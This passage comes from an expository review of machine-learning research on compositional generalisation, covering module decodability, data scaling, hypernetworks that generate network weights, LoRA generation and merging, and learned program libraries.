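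The table gives results for 16 modules, with up to three in each task. A linear decoder estimates the module strengths as weighted sums of its inputs. All values are R².

| Description of the task | Decoding from the description | Decoding from the third hidden layer | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rotated list | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
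| Written instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The most impressive result is in the bottom row. The very simple decoder could get nothing useful from the raw examples, but it recovered most of the information from the third layer. The perceptron had learned on its own to represent which modules were in use.

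The description mattered more in the grid world where an agent collects objects according to hidden preferences. With 16 preferences, Redhardt and colleagues report 92% accuracy on held-out tasks for each of the first three descriptions, but 82% for the reversible network and 84% for the interval shuffle. They could not test examples as a description there because the input would have been too long.

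Scores still fell when training left out a module or broke connected support, and when a few modules were rare, each appearing in about one training task. Making a few modules very common did not lower scores, so the problem seems to be too little training on some modules rather than imbalance itself.

### A small solution exists

Training could only find a solution that combines modules if a perceptron of reasonable size can contain one. This is not obvious, because the teacher multiplies module strengths by inputs and a ReLU network has no multiplication. Redhardt and colleagues get round this with the identity

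$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4},$$

which turns multiplication into squaring. ReLU neurons can approximate the curve of a square with short straight lines. With $n$ lines between 0 and 1, the error is at most $1/(4n^2)$, so ten lines keep it below or equal to 0.0025. The perceptron in the proof first adds up the chosen modules, then multiplies the resulting weights by the inputs. The number of multiplications depends on the size of the teacher's network and not on how many modules there are to choose from. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with $M$ modules, the perceptron needs

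$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M\right)$$

neurons, which is linear in $M$. Going from 16 modules to 32 would at most roughly double the requirement. The number of combinations of up to three modules would rise from 696 to 5,488, and a perceptron that memorised each combination separately would have to grow with that number.

The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the small solution. The first version of the paper was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The October 2025 revision changed "leads" to "can lead", tightened the theorem and listed the missing guarantee among the limitations. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training favours simple solutions, and that memorising becomes the more complicated option as the number of combinations grows. This is plausible, but such a preference can also favour a shortcut, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's context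 task.

### What decodability shows

Among perceptrons that varied in size and amount of training, those whose modules were easier to decode also did better on held-out tasks (R² between 0.84 and 1.00). This correlation held even when the perceptrons received the list of module strengths directly. Perceptrons that failed had lost this information by the deeper layers, so giving a network a clean description of the modules does not ensure that it can combine them.

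Redhardt and colleagues also proved that some decoder can recover the modules from the task description at least 90% of the time if the model is right in more than 99% of cases and any two tasks give the same output on fewer than 80% of inputs. This shows only that the description contains the information. The proof does not show that the decoder can be linear, and it does not cover the hidden layers, so the evidence on both points is experimental.

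The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that successful composition depends on linear representations. The perceptron might use the linear representation to compute its answer, or the representation might be a by-product of something else that helps it compose functions. To find out which, someone would have to change the representation inside a trained perceptron and see whether the output changed to match.

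Redhardt and colleagues looked for the same correlation in four image generators. They wrote 27 families of prompts for images such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. They used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each picture had the right parts, and a linear decoder to try to identify the same parts from the generator's hidden layers. Decodability accounted for about half of the variation in success between prompt families in FLUX.1-dev (R² = 0.49) and Stable Diffusion XL (0.50), and for more in Stable Diffusion 3.0 (0.66) and 3.5 (0.76).

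This is weaker evidence than the perceptron results. The decoder sensibly avoided layers that receive the prompt directly, but it mostly read layers close to the output. If the shirt is missing from the picture, it may well be missing from those layers too, in which case the decoder would detect the failure without explaining it. Also, no one outside the companies knows which of these combinations the generators were trained on.

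### More images or more combinations?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to predict two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. Each property has $n$ possible values, which makes $n^2$ combinations, and each value appears in $k$ of the training combinations. They selected the training checkpoint with the best test results, so their scores are, if anything, too high.

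With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, the network trained on six of the nine combinations and got almost everything right on new images of those six. On the other three, accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95%. For coloured digits, accuracy on the digit dropped by about 78%. The drop was not this large for every property, and in one dataset accuracy on orientation fell by only 3%.

Uselis and colleagues then trained on up to four times as many images, and accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%. But this experiment used $k = 1$, so each colour always came with the same shape. If every training image shows a red square, a blue circle or a green triangle, a network can name the shape correctly by using only the colour, and more images of the same combinations would not rule out this shortcut. Connected support fails here, and the training data do not determine the right answer for new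 combinations.

The $k = 2$ result is more worrying because the training data contain enough information to separate colour from shape. The images include red squares as well as red circles, so colour alone cannot identify the shape, yet the network still did not separate the two properties reliably.

More varied training data greatly improved accuracy on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues saw gains when they increased the number of values while keeping the number of images fixed. Because they left out one combination per value, this also raised the share of combinations in training, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten. Accuracy improved too when they kept the number of values fixed and only added combinations.

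Performance on new combinations improved in three stages as the share of combinations in training grew. With fewer than 10% in training, the network did no better than chance on new combinations, and a decoder had trouble identifying the properties. With 25% to 75%, the properties were easy to decode, but accuracy on new combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, accuracy passed 90% on most datasets, and each internal representation was close to the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

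### When two combinations are enough

Such sums make generalisation cheap. If the vector for a red square is exactly "red" plus "square", then

$$\text{blue square} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square} - \text{red circle},$$

so three combinations determine a fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that, when representations add up in this way and the vectors for the separate values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get every other combination right. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100.

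The 20 combinations also need connected support. If red and blue appear only with squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars, no chain of additions and subtractions of these combinations produces a red triangle.

Two combinations per value are enough once the representation is additive, but networks trained from scratch learned such a representation only after seeing most of the combinations. Pretraining might provide it instead. Uselis and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. With two combinations per value, the better model in each dataset was over 90% accurate on at least one property. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but neither was close to perfect overall. Both improved with more combinations.

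Uselis and Redhardt disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mean different things by "data". Redhardt and colleagues drew fresh examples of each task throughout training, so increasing the data meant adding new combinations. Uselis and colleagues found no comparable benefit from adding images of combinations already in the training set. Comparing percentages also exaggerates the difference, since three quarters of a ten-by-ten grid is 75 combinations, while 1% of a family of 100,000 tasks is 1,000. The image task was also harder, because the network had to extract the properties from pixels, while five of the six task descriptions encoded the module strengths directly.

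Work on language and on AI agents fits this reading. *-CFQ* (2020) extended the CFQ questions about films and found that larger training sets kept reducing errors, although composition remained difficult at every size. *CompoWorld* (2026) compared two sets of 1,000 recorded attempts at tasks, one from single simulated environments and one from environments joined together. A language model trained on the single environments scored 12.83 on an automation benchmark and 9.62 on a banking benchmark. The same model scored 33.33 and 17.53 when trained on the joined environments instead. The joined environments were also more complex and more varied, so the gain may not come from composition itself.

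### What modules can save

Even if plain networks can learn to compose, a modular network might learn from less. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, studied this for a network of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{g_1(U_1 x) + g_2(U_2 x) + \dots + g_K(U_K x)}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Each module $g_j$ receives only a few numbers, which the matrix $U_j$ extracts from an input of $m$ numbers. The network then adds up the modules' outputs. Because each module has few inputs, it has far fewer cases to cover, however large the full input is, as with the sparse interactions in *Learning by Analogy*.

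Boopathy and colleagues proved a version of this. The number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with $m$, but it need not grow with $m$ for a modular network on a task with matching structure. The proof treats the networks as linear functions of their weights, and the strict result applies when there are more data than weights.

In practice, a modular network with ordinary training did worse than a plain one on a task where the target was a sum of sine waves. Its modules were of the right kind, but training did not find the right inputs for them. Boopathy and colleagues fixed much of this by choosing each $U_j$ before the main training. They looked for the choice that let the network fit the data with the smallest weights, since fitting a wave along the wrong direction takes very large weights. With this start, the modular network needed fewer examples than either of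 the other two networks, although the number still grew with $m$.

Most of these tests involve new inputs to a single function, but one tests new combinations. In that test, the network had to classify all of several photographs joined into one input. The modular network with the new starting point could handle combinations of classes that were absent from training.

A designer might prefer a plain network that develops modules when the task calls for them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found a way to encourage this. Their basic task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output depends on only one input. An ordinary network can mix all four inputs and later cancel out the parts it doesn't need. If each neuron's noise grows with its activity, the cancellation is no longer exact, so mixing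 becomes costly. Qian and colleagues got the same effect without noise by adding a penalty to the training error:

$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} W_{\ell,ij}^2\, h_{\ell,j}^2.$$

Here $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activity of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $i$ in the next layer. A neuron adds a large penalty if it is both very active and strongly connected. With this penalty, a fully connected network separated into four channels. The usual penalty on large weights did not have this effect.

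Even with the penalty, the number of examples needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues explain that the training data have to show, for each output, that the other inputs make no difference. If one input needs ten examples, their formula gives roughly 4 × 10⁴ = 40,000 for four inputs, before allowing for noise. A learner with the structure built in might need only about ten.

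Networks built with modules did generalise further, though not in every run. Qian and colleagues trained three designs on a bell-shaped function of two numbers, using only points where both numbers had the same sign. Only the modular network was usually just as accurate when the signs differed. In two or three runs out of 20, however, it learned a different function that also fitted the training points but had a ridge in the untrained region. Training only on same-sign points is much like training on data with disconnected support.

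Other work also suggests that built-in structure can help without making networks much larger. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a study that trained more than 5,000 vision models, reports that a design favouring composition improved results considerably with few extra weights. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) finds that the network that processes the data can be much smaller when a hypernetwork turns the task code into weights than when the code is just another input, as it was for Redhardt's perceptrons.

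### Why did the earlier plain networks fail?

The perceptrons' success seems to conflict with the hyperteacher experiments of Schug and colleagues, where the non-modular methods MAML and ANIL scored only about 60%, but the two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

| | Schug and colleagues | Redhardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | examples | strengths, instruction or examples |
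| Use of the description | changes the weights | is part of the input |
| Possible combinations | 36 (up to 2 of 8 modules) | 696 (up to 3 of 16 modules) |
| Non-modular learners | MAML, ANIL | perceptrons, transformers |

Having only examples cannot fully explain MAML's poor results, because a perceptron that also had only examples scored 0.97. How each method uses the examples may matter more. The perceptron learned during training how to get from examples to modules, and its weights then stayed fixed. MAML has to reach every task from the same starting weights, in what *Modular meta-learning* (2018) describes as a few steps of gradient descent, and those weights may not be close enough to every combination. That would also explain why MAML did badly on the combinations it had trained on, which a failure to recombine would not explain.

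MAML and ANIL are also not fully independent tests. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) compared the features they learn on two image benchmarks and found them about as similar as features from two runs of the same method. The failures of MAML and ANIL on the hyperteacher may therefore count as one piece of evidence against one style of learning.

The number of combinations probably matters too. Schug's hypernetworks did well after training on only three quarters of 36 combinations, and Redhardt's perceptrons improved as the number of tasks grew. Modules may therefore be most useful when there are few combinations, and a plain network may catch up when there are many. Redhardt and colleagues say that design still affects how much data a network needs. But they did not report results for MAML or ANIL on their larger task families, so it is unclear how much of the earlier failure came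 from the method and how much from the small number of tasks.

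## Can a network write the weights of an unseen function?

For each new task, the hypernetworks of Schug and colleagues had to search for a code in many small steps. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, Fehr and Torr (2026) trained a hypernetwork that takes three examples of a function and writes the weights of a small network for it in one pass. They tested it on functions absent from training, including combinations of trained ones.

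### From three examples to a working network

The puzzles come from ARC-1D, a version of ARC in which each grid is a single row of coloured cells. Fehr and Torr used 14 transformations, such as moving a block by one cell, mirroring it or removing stray cells. Each episode has one query and a support set of three input-output pairs.

1. An encoder $\phi$, itself a small transformer, compresses the support set $Z$ into a latent code, $z = \phi(Z)$.
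2. A decoder $\psi$ turns the code into the weights of the target network, $w = \psi(z)$.
3. The target network, a three-layer transformer, receives the query $x'$ and answers $f(x'; w)$. It runs alone, with no access to the support set or the hypernetwork.

The decoder has two layers:

$$h = \text{GELU}(W_1 z), \qquad w = W_2 h,$$

where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Nobody tells the hypernetwork what the right weights are. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the target network's average error on all four pairs in the episode:

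$$L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x; w), y\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one pair. Including the query penalises weights that reproduce the three examples and nothing else.

The decoder writes 1,204 numbers. These are all of the target network's weights except the ones that turn colours into vectors, which it shares with the encoder. The parameter counts in the appendix imply that $h$ has only eight entries, so

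$$w = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + \dots + h_8 c_8,$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_8$ are the columns of $W_2$. Every network that this hypernetwork can write is therefore a mixture of the same eight sets of weights. In geometric terms, all the generated weights lie in one learned eight-dimensional subspace of a 1,204-dimensional space. The linear hypernetworks of Schug and colleagues also add up modules in this way, but their identification theorem does not cover a three-layer transformer or functions applied one after another.

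### One small network per function

Fehr and Torr had a practical reason for wanting separate networks. Separate 2,400-weight transformers, each trained on one transformation, scored 98.9% on average. A single transformer of the same size, trained on all 14, scored 74.0% even with the transformation specified. Most of the drop came from flipping, mirroring and two of the moves, and larger shared transformers closed the gap.

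*On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* gives a theory for this saving. Suppose each input consists of $m_1$ numbers, the description of the function consists of $m_2$ numbers, and the error must stay below $\varepsilon$. For functions with a bounded slope, the paper proves that the target network needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-m_1}$ weights, as many as the hardest single function would need by itself. A network that receives a fixed-length code for the function as an extra input needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(m_1+m_2)}$. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 weights compared with at least 10,000, ignoring constants.

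The hypernetwork has weights of its own, but if all the target weights can be mixed from a few components, as in Fehr and Torr's decoder, the total number of weights grows only as $\varepsilon^{-m_1} + \varepsilon^{-m_2}$, which is 200 in the example. "Modularity" here means that the target network can be as small as one dedicated to a single function. The functions need not share parts, and the theorems don't guarantee that training finds the right weights or that they work for functions outside the training set.

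In Fehr and Torr's experiment, the network that runs is small, but the hypernetwork that generates it has about 10,000 weights. A shared transformer with roughly as many weights as the hypernetwork learned from fewer examples when given the name of the transformation.

Fehr and Torr trained two versions of the hypernetwork, both of which wrote target networks of about 1,400 weights. The decoder received the three examples in both versions, and in one it also received a label that identified the transformation.

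| Test | With task label | Without task label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformations, exact match | 93.0% | 57.4% |
| Held-out compositions, exact match | 0.05% | 1.00% |
| Held-out compositions, token accuracy | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| Withheld transformations, exact match | 0.29% | 9.14% |
| Withheld transformations, token accuracy | 68.5% | 81.9% |

The 57.4% affects how to interpret every result below it, because without a label the hypernetwork often failed to write a correct network even for a transformation it had trained on.

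When the generated networks work, they carry out general functions. Fehr and Torr generated one set of weights per transformation, froze it and tested it on queries from other episodes. Accuracy stayed close to that on the original query. The weights therefore generalise to new inputs and encode more than the three examples.

Related functions also get similar weights. When the weights were generated without the transformation's label, a linear classifier identified the transformation from them 60.9% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The overlaps were mostly between related transformations, such as moves by different distances. (When the label was used to generate the weights, the classifier was unsurprisingly right every time.) But a space in which related functions are close together need not contain their compositions; for example, "mirror, then fill" might be far from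 both "mirror" and "fill".

### Ten held-out compositions

Each of the ten test compositions joins two trained transformations, and the three examples show the combined effect. Without the label, the hypernetwork got 20 of 2,000 answers exactly right, all from three of the ten compositions. Sixteen came from removing stray cells from a multicoloured row and then mirroring it, three from filling and then mirroring, and one from applying two kinds of stray-cell removal one after the other. With the label, it got one of 2,000 right.

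Fehr and Torr describe this as partial compositional generalisation, but the evidence for "partial" is mainly token accuracy. This is weak evidence because copying the input can also score highly, as with Ingram and Merritt's grids. For example, if a solid block of four cells moves three places in a row of 25, three cells lose their colour and three gain it, so copying would get 76% of the cells right. Fehr and Torr do not report the scores for copying the input or for applying only one of the two transformations. Until someone measures both, we cannot tell whether 75.5% reflects partial composition or none.

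The comparison between the two versions is also imperfect because the labelled version received unfamiliar inputs at test, which may partly explain its failures. No label exists for a composition, so Fehr and Torr added the vectors of its two parts. The hypernetwork had never received such a sum in training, and the sum is the same whichever transformation comes first. For a withheld transformation, they set the vector to zero. Training also did little to make the labelled version use the examples, since the label alone identified the function. Removing the label probably does help, but on the compositions the two versions differed by only 19 answers.

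Several things could explain the failure. The encoder may have encoded the examples incorrectly, as it often did for trained transformations. The right weights may lie outside the eight-dimensional subspace, since training included no compositions and the loss therefore didn't encourage the subspace to include weights for them. The transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on sine waves also did poorly on sums when their training data contained none. Or the target network may be too small. About 1,400 weights are enough for most single transformations, but two in a row might need more layers.

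Two further experiments could separate these explanations. The first is to train a network directly on each composition, using the same size of network, to test whether it can represent the function. Fehr and Torr did this only for single transformations. If it can, the second experiment is to keep $W_2$ fixed and search for eight numbers that make the target network carry out the composition. Finding them would suggest that the problem is in the first half of the hypernetwork, while failing to find them would suggest that it is in the subspace.

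### Withheld transformations

Fehr and Torr tested wholly new transformations by leaving out each of the 14 in turn and training on the other 13. The average without a label was 9.14%, but the individual results were very uneven.

| Withheld transformation | Exact match | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern copy | 96% | 99.5% |
| Move two cells towards a target | 20% | 95.5% |
| Move by a varying distance | 8% | 86.1% |
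| Remove stray cells, multicoloured | 4% | 81.1% |
| The other ten | 0% | 46.9% to 92.0% |

Without pattern copy, the average falls to 2.5%. When pattern copy was left out of training, its multicoloured version was still included. A one-colour pattern looks like a special case of a multicoloured one, so the hypernetwork may have needed only the function it had already learned. The reverse test fits this explanation, because a hypernetwork trained on the one-colour version got nothing right on the multicoloured one. If this explanation is right, the 96% is closer to generalisation to new inputs than to generalisation to a new function.

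The other three successes were also on transformations similar to ones in training, and the samples are very small. Every score is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 answers per transformation (five test puzzles in each of five training runs). If so, the 4% score is a single correct answer. Flipping, mirroring, filling, hollowing out and scaling all scored zero.

The moves by one, two and three cells also scored zero, with token accuracies of 92.0%, 91.2% and 91.8%. A model that moved the block one cell too far or not far enough would get two cells wrong in a 25-cell row, and so score 92% on all three. A model that copied its input would do worse as the distance grew, scoring 92%, 84% and 76% if the solid block was long enough. The hypernetwork had therefore probably written a network for a neighbouring move from its training. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues gave in-context learners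 unfamiliar functions, the learners used whichever function class from training fitted best.

### New weights for old functions

Other work on weight generation reports more success, but it usually varies something other than the function. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, trained hypernetworks to write networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers, a quantity called the L1 norm. The obvious method is $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two hidden neurons per input. The hypernetworks more often found an approximate version of

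$$|x| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x) + x,$$

which needs one neuron per input and one more to handle the sum of all the inputs.

Some of these hypernetworks had memorised which hidden neuron served which input. Others chose a new assignment each time, and one of those also wrote reasonably accurate networks for more than 16 inputs and for other numbers of hidden neurons. This is real productivity, although the function at each size is still a sum of absolute values.

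*Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (Zhou, 2026) presents a hypernetwork that predicts one weight at a time from the weight's position, a description of the target network and a description of the task. It was tested on target networks with unseen shapes, but only on tasks it had been trained on. On a standard image benchmark, networks of varying width averaged 91.45% whether or not their shape had appeared in training. When depth varied, the average fell from 88.4% on trained shapes to 84.3% on new ones, largely because of one network that was deeper than any in training. Zhou also trained a single hypernetwork on six tasks, from images to formulas, and it handled all of them fairly well, but Zhou did not test it on a task outside those six.

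Other generators learn from finished networks. Researchers train many networks as usual, save their weights as checkpoints, and fit a generative model to the checkpoints as they would to images. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined four such methods and found that they mostly reproduced or averaged their training checkpoints. For HyperDiffusion, which generates networks that encode three-dimensional shapes, 94.4% of outputs lay within a distance of 10 of a training checkpoint, although the training checkpoints were all at least 50 apart.

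Zeng and colleagues also compared the generators with the trivial alternative of adding random noise to a checkpoint. For three of the methods, adding noise produced networks about as accurate and novel as the generator's. The fourth, p-diff, did better than noise but no better than averaging 16 checkpoints. Changing the size of the generator, the length of training or the regularisation did not fix the problem.

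Part of the difficulty is again that the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the same network can be represented by a huge number of different weight arrangements. In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) designed a generator that treats all these orderings alike. They trained it on 10,000 digit classifiers and measured how similar each generated network was to its closest match in the training collection, with 1 meaning identical weights up to scaling. The average similarity was 0.553, almost the same as the 0.557 between independently trained classifiers. The most accurate rival method scored 0.941, so its networks were nearly copies of training examples. Classifiers from the new generator were 94.4% accurate, compared with 95.9% for the originals.

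A generator can therefore avoid memorising checkpoints, at least for small networks. But these classifiers all do the same task, and Piven and colleagues did not test unseen tasks. The closest they came was an experiment on predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the generator on networks for California (code 0) and Puerto Rico (code 1), then used codes in between to generate new networks. Across both places, these did about as well as averaging the predictions of one California network and one Puerto Rico network. A code not used in training produced a working network, but its function was a compromise between two trained functions, not a composition in which one feeds into the other.

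Zeng and colleagues note that hypernetworks trained on task performance are a separate case. Fehr and Torr's hypernetwork was never given a finished set of weights, so it had no checkpoints to copy. It could still memorise functions, and the results on moves suggest that it often did.

### Generating updates for a language model

Generating all the weights of a large language model remains out of reach, so researchers generate small changes to an existing one. The usual form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

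$$W' = W + BA.$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the update takes only 32,768 numbers.

*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) similarly used a hypernetwork to write small add-on modules for a text model from descriptions of unseen tasks. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) generate LoRA updates from a plain-language description. They trained their hypernetwork either to reproduce existing updates or, as Fehr and Torr did, to reduce the error on the tasks themselves. With the second method, results on unseen tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. They also report that the reproduced updates matched the originals on nine benchmarks used in training.

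In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a network to generate a weight update from a handful of unlabelled prompts. They report average gains of up to 30% on unseen benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and code, but they measure these gains against the best updates trained for other tasks, which is a weak baseline. According to *vSFT* (2026), developers now also use generated updates to load documents, code repositories and agent skills into a model.

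These results are useful, but "unseen" means less when the base model has already trained on much of the internet. A language model may be able to solve a coding problem before the update, and an update that improves the format or focus of its answers would raise its score without adding a new function. Fehr and Torr's target network has no such prior ability.

The best test of composition with generated updates comes from speech. In *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from Kimi-Audio, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about recordings. They trained on 4.5 million examples, then built 29 test tasks by combining simple abilities, such as recognising a speaker's language or gender. One task might ask for the genders of three speakers in order, or for the language of whichever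 speaker talks longer. They searched the training data for each task and found no example of the exact form for 18 of the 29.

They compared an ordinary LoRA, which is the same for every instruction, with updates that a hypernetwork generates for each instruction. On each task, a system's result is given as a percentage of the best result among the five systems, so an overall score of 100 means that a system was the best of the five on every task, not that its results were perfect.

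| System | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, no update | 57.63 |
| One LoRA, rank 4 | 92.02 |
| One LoRA, rank 80 | 86.81 |
| Generated from a single vector for the instruction | 90.99 |
| Generated from all the words of the instruction | 98.35 |

On the three-speaker task, the word-by-word version named the genders correctly 80.2% of the time and the rank-4 LoRA 62.6%, although both recognised one speaker about equally well. The rank-80 LoRA has about as many trainable weights as the hypernetwork, so size does not explain the gain. The advantage also held on the 18 tasks with no exact match in training, with scores of 98.14 against 88.98.

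The version that compresses the instruction into one vector did no better than an ordinary LoRA, perhaps because a single vector may not preserve which ability applies to which speaker. *SHINE* (2026) similarly argues that narrow bottlenecks confine earlier generators to simple tasks, and Fehr and Torr's bottleneck is only eight numbers.

This is decent evidence that generating weights can help a model recombine abilities, but not that the hypernetwork wrote the composed function, because Kimi-Audio still receives the whole instruction and performs most of the task. Guo and colleagues expect the updates mainly to activate abilities the model already has. They trained with only one random seed, though the advantage also appeared in a second audio model and at three update sizes.

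### Does adding two updates combine two skills?

If one LoRA teaches a model to reverse a string and another teaches it to shift one, the cheapest way to get both would be to add the two updates. A simple case shows what addition leaves out. Suppose the base model returns its input unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity $I$. Adding $\Delta_1$ turns it into a model that reverses four digits, and adding $\Delta_2$ instead turns it into one that shifts them. Running the first of these models and then the second gives

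$$(I + \Delta_2)(I + \Delta_1) = I + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_2\Delta_1.$$

Adding the updates gives only $I + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. For the input 4719, the correct answer is 1749, but the model with both updates returns 12, −5, 15, −1. It would return the same numbers if the shift were supposed to come first, because the order of the updates doesn't affect their sum.

The missing term, $\Delta_2\Delta_1$, is the effect of the second update on the changes made by the first. It is small when both updates are small, and zero when the second does not act on what the first changes. Addition should therefore work for slight adjustments and for skills that act on separate things, such as colour and shape, but fail when one skill has to act on the other's result.

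A language model has many layers, so an early layer could in principle apply one update and a later layer the other. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to pause the recycling of LoRAs, argues that this does not happen for linked facts. If one update encodes who a person's employer is and another encodes where that employer is based, adding the two updates to a simplified transformer does not yield the city where the person's employer is based. The argument extends to weighted sums and to weights picked for each input, and it still applies when the library contains updates for other two-step questions.

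The experimental evidence is mixed, which fits this analysis. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) tests a model on word problems with very large numbers, which the model has to solve by writing a short program. The table shows the paper's results for separate updates in mathematics and code and for several ways of merging them.

| Update | Correct | Invalid programs |
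|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 11.75% | 562 |
| Code only | 7.96% | 159 |
| Simple addition (task arithmetic) | 11.90% | 232 |
| One update trained on both | 13.49% | 413 |
| Best merging method | 15.69% | 201 |

Simply adding the updates reduced the number of invalid programs by 330 but produced almost no additional correct answers. The merged model had evidently learned to write valid code without becoming much better at solving the problems. The best method, which reduces interference between the updates, beat joint training, but the skills in this test overlap heavily and all the scores are low.

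Other methods get better results by training on the combination. *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (2025) describes LoRA Soups as averaging separately trained models and then fine-tuning the mixture on data from the target task. This may be useful in a product, but the composition is no longer held out, so the results don't show whether the method generalises to unseen combinations.

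*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes to learn the interaction between updates. It stacks the thin matrices of all the updates and puts a small matrix $G$ between them:

$$\Delta W = B_{\text{stack}}\, G\, A_{\text{stack}}.$$

If $G$ is the identity, this is plain addition. The off-diagonal entries of $G$ let what one update detects control what another changes. In the digit example, with $\Delta_1 = B_1A_1$ and $\Delta_2 = B_2A_2$, the missing term $B_2(A_2B_1)A_1$ has this form. A suitable $G$ could therefore supply it, at least in a linear model, but each order of the two skills would need a separate $G$.

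A developer can also apply the updates in turn instead of merging them, passing the output of one run to the next. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) includes this among its baselines, along with a LoRA trained on the composed task. Applying the updates in turn preserves their order and keeps the term that addition loses, but it takes one run of the model per skill, and someone has to split the task into steps beforehand.

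## Does a learned vocabulary of operations help?

Several systems try to learn the steps of a task instead of relying on someone to specify them. They learn a set of reusable operations from data and represent a new function as a short program made of those operations, whereas Fehr and Torr's hypernetwork represented it as one set of weights.

### Libraries and latent programs

The system in *DreamCoder* (2020) grows a library of operations by alternating between two kinds of work. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, and a neural network proposes which operations to try. While "asleep", it looks for fragments that recur in the successful programs, adds some of them to the library, and trains the neural network on programs sampled from the enlarged library. As *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) explains, a fragment earns a place only if it reduces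 the total description length,

$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library}).$$

Suppose we measure a program's length by its number of operations, and ten programs each contain "shift, shift, shift". Those fragments total 30 operations. Defining a new operation, "shift by three", takes three operations and using it ten times takes another ten, which saves 17. If only one program contained the fragment, adding the new operation would increase the total from three to four.

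DreamCoder builds its library by composing operations that the designer supplied, as *MathDSL* (2024) describes in an application to mathematics. A good library makes long programs much easier to find, but it does not expand the set of functions that can be built from the original operations.

Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, did without hand-written operations. The encoder of their latent program network turns each example pair into a vector and averages the vectors into a latent code $z$. A decoder then takes the code and a new input and writes the output. The encoder's code is only a first guess. At test time, the network checks how well the code explains the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and improves it in small steps, with all weights fixed:

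$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \nabla_z \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

In one task, the network had to work out a hidden 4-by-4 pattern from examples and paste it into a grid. Using 100 steps of search raised accuracy from 8.6% to 99.5% on familiar kinds of pattern and from 0% to 88% on unfamiliar ones. On ARC's evaluation puzzles, search doubled accuracy from 7.75% to 15.5%, about the same as fine-tuning a whole network on each puzzle's examples achieved.

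Search can evidently correct a poor first guess, as long as some code makes the decoder compute the right function. But the code is a single vector, and nothing encourages it to consist of reusable parts. Macfarlane and Bonnet themselves suggested discrete programs as a way to improve composition. A learned space is also not always easier to search. In experiments with a simple simulated robot, *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) found that a basic trial-and-error search directly through programs clearly beat the best methods that searched learned spaces.

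### Learning the words and the interpreter together

Macfarlane and Bonnet followed their own suggestion in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, written with two colleagues. Their Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) has a vocabulary of 512 tokens, which have no meaning before training.

1. An encoder reads a few examples of a function and gives each token a probability at each position in a short program.
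2. An interpreter applies the first token to the input, which produces an intermediate sequence. It applies the second token to that sequence, and so on, using the same small network every time. A "skip" token leaves the sequence unchanged, so programs can vary in length.
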